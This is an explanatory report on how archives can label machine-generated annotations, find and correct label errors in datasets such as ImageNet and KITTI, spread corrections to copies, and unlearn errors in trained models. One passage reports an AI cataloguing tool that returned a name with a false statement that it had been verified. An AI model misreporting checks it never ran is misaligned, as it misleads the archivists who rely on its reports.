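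*Institutional Books 1.0*, a dataset of Harvard's digitised books, marks each field's origin in the field's name. The name ends in "src" if the content came from the source collection and in "gen" if the dataset's makers generated it, so a developer can drop all the generated fields with one line of code. However, "src" shows only that the content came from Harvard's catalogue, not whether a person wrote it.

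### Are these records worth the trouble?

Cost is a serious objection for small archives. Murray and Sternfeld warn that new provenance systems need staff, training and maintenance, and that archives may come to depend on outside companies. These concerns apply mostly to signed credentials and shared ledgers. Having captioning software save its name, its version and the date with each caption costs far less, and this information is almost impossible to reconstruct years later.

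Detailed records can also harm people. Murray and Sternfeld note that recording a creator's identity or the exact location of a photograph could endanger someone once the file circulates. For most annotations, an archive can name the institution and the software without naming any employee.

Losing a quarter of the labels can remove more than half of the benefit of filtering. In the archive with 80,000 machine captions and 20,000 human ones, suppose that a quarter of the machine captions have lost their labels. A developer who drops every caption labelled as machine-made is left with 20,000 captions of each kind, and 5 percent of them are wrong, compared with 2 percent if no labels had been lost.

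Archives can reduce this risk by labelling human work as well. Since 2020, field 883 has had a code for data that no machine helped to generate. A developer can then keep only the annotations with that code and treat unlabelled ones as of unknown origin.

Labels can also be false. Bryant and Dortmund describe a test in which an AI tool had to check names against the Library of Congress's official list. The tool returned "Bukowski, Charles, 1920-1994" with a statement that the name had been verified, but the official form has no dates. Such a statement in a model's output is therefore poor evidence that a check took place. The cataloguing system should record a review only when a person or a separate program has carried one out.

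Finally, people may not read the labels. NARA shows the public which tags, transcriptions and translations in its catalogue are machine-made, but a visitor in a hurry can easily ignore this. Software is more dependable, because an automatic rule, such as the German National Library's preference for subjects assigned by people, works even if no visitor notices a label.

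## Can errors be found and corrected after they have been copied?

Often they can, but finding an error is easier than correcting every copy of it. Software can find most random errors in a set of picture labels within seconds. It also finds many systematic ones, as long as correct labels outnumber them. It tends to miss a mistake that nearly all similar items share. Correcting a record doesn't change its copies or any model already trained on the old version.

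There are three main ways to look for wrong annotations:

| Method | What the software compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Use a trained model | The stored label with the model's predictions | Errors the model has learned as a rule |
| Use similar records | The record with its neighbours | Errors that most of the neighbours share |
| Use an outside authority | The record with an official list or reference work | Valid entries on the wrong item, and mistakes in the authority |

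### Comparing labels with a model's predictions

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a widely used method based on disagreements between a model and its labels. It has five steps:

1. Divide the archive into four parts, train a model on three of them and have it predict labels for the fourth. Repeat this until every item has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
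2. Calculate a threshold for each label, which is the average probability that the models give it on the items that carry it.
3. For each item, find the labels whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable.
4. Flag the item if this label differs from the stored one.
5. Remove the flagged items and train a new model on the rest.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8 for "lighthouse" and 0.6 for "water tower". If a picture is labelled "lighthouse" but the model gives it a probability of 0.3 for "lighthouse" and 0.65 for "water tower", only the "water tower" probability reaches its threshold, so the method flags the picture as possibly mislabelled. Separate thresholds help when a model is overconfident about some labels. In ImageNet, the method estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the broader label "projectile".

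Confident learning requires training new models, because a model that has memorised a wrong label will predict that label. The label-swap audit, which Li and colleagues published in November 2026, works on the finished model instead. For each picture, it calculates the gradient, a list of the small parameter changes that would make the model fit the label better. These changes shrink once the model has memorised the label, but their pattern remains. A picture of a cat labelled "dog" produces a pattern typical of neither cats nor dogs. The audit then tries the closest other label, in this case "cat", and flags the picture if the new pattern matches those of cat pictures better than the old pattern matched those of dog pictures.

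The table shows how well this worked on one of the two image models tested, after the model had memorised nearly all its wrong labels. The paper gives the share of errors found for the two sets of human labels, and the other shares are calculated from its published error rates.

| Labels | Wrong labels | Errors found | Flagged labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 categories, random errors | 20% | 94% | 98% |
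| 10 categories, each error in a fixed direction | 20% | 85% | 96% |
| 10 categories, labels by people | 39% | 72% | 97% |
| 100 categories, labels by people | 41% | 45% | 96% |
| Food photographs, labels from the web | 19% | 50% | 74% |

Errors between similar categories, such as two kinds of tree, were the hardest to find. The audit was also much weaker on text, where it rated a wrong label as more suspicious than a correct one 72 percent of the time on average, compared with 95 percent for pictures.

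An audit of 5,000 pictures took 14 to 27 seconds on one graphics processor, while confident learning needed about 23 minutes to train its four models. In 11 comparisons, the two methods separated wrong labels from right ones about equally well. The audit raised fewer false alarms, but confident learning estimated the total error rate more accurately.

The second row of the table shows that systematic errors can sometimes be found. In that test, 40 percent of the labels in each affected category were wrong, so the correct label was still the most common. Neither method is likely to find an error that affects every item of a given kind.

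Detection may also fail when most labels in the whole category are correct. Most memos in the tobacco archive had the right label, but models still learned to repeat many of the wrong labels. Larson and Leach found that confident learning gave these wrong labels high confidence scores, and concluded that only human review could establish the error rate. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports a similar loss of sensitivity when a model learns a systematic error. It recommends treating the results as signs of possible bias, not as error rates.

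Missing annotations are another weak point, because there is no label to check. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, studied pedestrian labels in KITTI, a dataset of street scenes. At least 18 percent were missing or badly placed. Software suggested possible errors, and people answered short questions about them, such as whether the object was a real human. This recovered hundreds of errors with less work than relabelling the pictures, but even the best detection methods missed up to 66 percent of the errors.

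### Comparing a record with similar records

Goudey and colleagues illustrate the second approach with eight protein records whose sequences are more than 95 percent identical. Six list a roundworm as the source of the protein, and two list a human. Such similar sequences are unlikely to come from such different species, so the two human records look wrong. Standard searches could still miss them, because the two records make up a quarter of the group and these searches usually look for errors that make up a small fraction, sometimes as little as 1 percent.

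The researchers propose using more of the connections between records. Software could include less similar sequences but give them less weight, and add records from databases with different curators. It could also trace how each annotation passed from record to record, and rate an annotation as less reliable if it came through a long chain of untested proteins. The researchers make a good case for this network approach but don't measure how many more errors it would find.

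Comparing a record with similar ones can't reveal an error that most of them share. Among enzymes wrongly labelled "mandelate racemase", for example, a correct label could look like the mistake. Software also can't tell how many of the labels were copied from one source if the records don't name that source.

### Checking against an outside authority

Software can check subject headings against the Library of Congress's official list online. Tang and Jiang built a system in which a language model suggests headings for a book and software looks up each one in the Library's live data. The lookup shows whether the heading exists and returns its official form and related headings. The model uses these results to revise its suggestions, which then go to a cataloguer with links to the official entries. A library could run the same lookup on headings already in its catalogue. Librarians who tried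 the tools liked them, but Tang and Jiang don't report how many errors the tools prevented.

Chan (2026), in *Grounding AI Subject Cataloguing in Standards and Policy*, extended the idea by letting Anthropic's Claude look up headings repeatedly as it works. The lookup also shows whether a heading allows a place name after it. In preliminary tests, this wasn't enough. A heading such as "Architecture – Ontario – Toronto – History – 20th century" has several parts, and the rules for combining them are in a manual with more than 300 instruction sheets. When Chan asked Claude to justify some of its choices, it replied that it had relied on its training instead of the manual. Chan is making the manual searchable for the model and has designed a test of whether this helps, but hasn't reported results yet.

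The lookup also can't catch a valid heading on the wrong book, or a mistake in the list itself.

### How did researchers re-annotate ImageNet?

The 2026 re-annotation of ImageNet combined all three approaches with human judgement. One pass by trained annotators with good guidelines wasn't enough, though Volkov and colleagues had expected it to be.

The team trained seven people and gave each one groups of related categories. Before labelling, the annotators studied the pictures and wrote working definitions in a shared table. For each picture, they saw up to five objects suggested by one model and the 20 most likely labels according to another. The team revised its rules as new questions came up, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. It then began a second pass with the final rules and suggestions from stronger models. The work covers the validation pictures but not the training set.

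Outside sources helped the annotators identify difficult animals. They traced one photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and this confirmed that the snake was a sidewinder. They also consulted iNaturalist, which is useful but not fully independent, since its users see a model's suggestions too.

An earlier case study in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) showed why a second pass was worthwhile. Annotators reviewed selected pictures on which GPT-4o disagreed with the team's new labels. They saw the answers of GPT-4o and another model, the original ImageNet label and the team's own label, without being told which was which. In about half of these cases, they replaced the team's label with GPT-4o's or added GPT-4o's to it.

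People and models can therefore catch each other's mistakes. Replacing the human labels with GPT-4o's would have fixed many errors but introduced many new ones. The 50 percent figure applies only to disputed pictures; across all 31,250 pictures in the study, GPT-4o's answer was acceptable under the new labels about 82 percent of the time. Reviewing only disagreements also misses pictures on which the annotator and the model made the same mistake.

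Suggestions may also sway annotators. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge this risk, even though they hid which model had made each suggestion. Their case study had no comparison group that reviewed the pictures without suggestions, so some of the accepted answers may reflect persuasion rather than better judgement. An archive could test for this by including deliberately wrong suggestions for items with known answers and counting how many the annotators accept. It could also ask annotators to record their own answer before seeing any suggestions, although they might then overlook labels that the suggestions would have brought to mind.

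*JABER* (2026) proposes a statistical method that, when annotators and models agree, estimates both how likely the label is to be correct and how likely they are to share a bias. The method updates both estimates as new judgements come in.

### Why doesn't a correction reach the copies?

A copy is a separate record, so someone has to learn of any correction to the original and apply it to the copy. Even well-known corrections may go unused. Researchers have published several corrected versions of ImageNet's labels, but Volkov and colleagues report that most people still use the 2012 originals. One likely reason is that scores on the new labels aren't directly comparable with a decade of published results. The corrected versions also disagree with one another, so it isn't obvious which to adopt.

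*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) notes that researchers may use different versions of a dataset interchangeably if the versions aren't clearly numbered. It isn't uncommon for researchers to keep using a dataset after its makers withdraw it, even in peer-reviewed papers. There seems to be no general measurement of how many users switch to a corrected dataset, or how long they take.

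*The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) reports that 833 retracted papers were cited on 900 Wikipedia pages, although some of those pages may mention the retraction.

A correction can reach a copy automatically only if the copy keeps a stable identifier for its source, such as a permanent record number, and the source can be linked to its replacement. *A Model for Data Citation in Astronomical Research using Digital Object Identifiers* (2018) describes such a link for astronomy datasets. Each dataset gets a permanent identifier that nobody can delete, and a corrected dataset can carry the note "is new version of" with the old dataset's identifier.

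*Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a similar planned system for a shared collection of AI test results. Nobody may edit a record once it is in the collection. A correction becomes a new record, and the old and new records link to each other. A record based on faulty data stays in the collection with a retraction flag and a short reason, so that people can still reproduce earlier analyses. Neither system had been tested on a real dispute or a corrected publication when its designers described it.

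Many corrections are already machine-readable. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* cites links between EU laws and their corrections, published lists of errors in internet standards, and retraction data from Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. The training datasets it examined lacked these notices. When a notice appeared in the prompt, larger models chose the corrected version, but the study didn't test whether notices in the training data have the same effect.

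Every holder of a copy still has to check for such notices. In the water tower example, a correction must pass from the historical society to the state library, then to the dataset, and then to the next model. If each step succeeds 80 percent of the time, only about half of all corrections reach the model. Automatic updates would help, but they would spread a mistaken correction just as quickly, so archives should keep the old version and record who changed it.

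### Can a trained model unlearn an error?

The most direct way to fix a model is to correct its training data and train it again. Li and colleagues retrained models without the examples their audit had flagged. Accuracy rose in all 22 tests with wrong labels, by 11.6 points on average, whereas removing the same number of random examples changed it by less than two points. Correcting the labels automatically would be riskier than removing the examples. In a typical test, the audit proposed the true label for only 73 percent of the wrongly labelled pictures.

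Deleting wrong labels may not be enough to correct a systematic error. Suppose an archive has labelled all 1,000 of its water towers "lighthouse", and an archivist finds 600 of them. If the archivist deletes those 600 labels, the other 400 water towers are still all labelled "lighthouse", and a new model trained on them will learn the same error. If the archivist relabels those 600 instead, correct labels outnumber wrong ones 600 to 400. Relabelling only 300 would leave the wrong labels in the majority, 700 to 300.

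*Few-Shot Unlearning by Model Inversion* (2022) describes an experiment on a model that had learned from mislabelled handwritten sevens. Correcting the model's answers worked much better than erasing the influence of every mislabelled example, because erasure made the model's response to those digits unpredictable.

Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers are also studying machine unlearning, which changes a trained model to remove the influence of particular examples. They first developed it to delete private data. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) applies it to wrong labels and notes that unlearning often takes only a few passes through the data, while full retraining can take hundreds.

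Both approaches depend on how many of the errors people have found. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) explains that even a model retrained from scratch isn't a perfect standard when some errors remain unidentified, because it learns from them again. The problem gets harder as the share of identified errors falls.

Gou and colleagues found that some wrong associations are easy to weaken when the wrong answers are deliberate, but errors from a real archive may be harder to isolate.

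Fixing the model does not correct the captions it has already written, so the archive must still find those captions and check or redo them.
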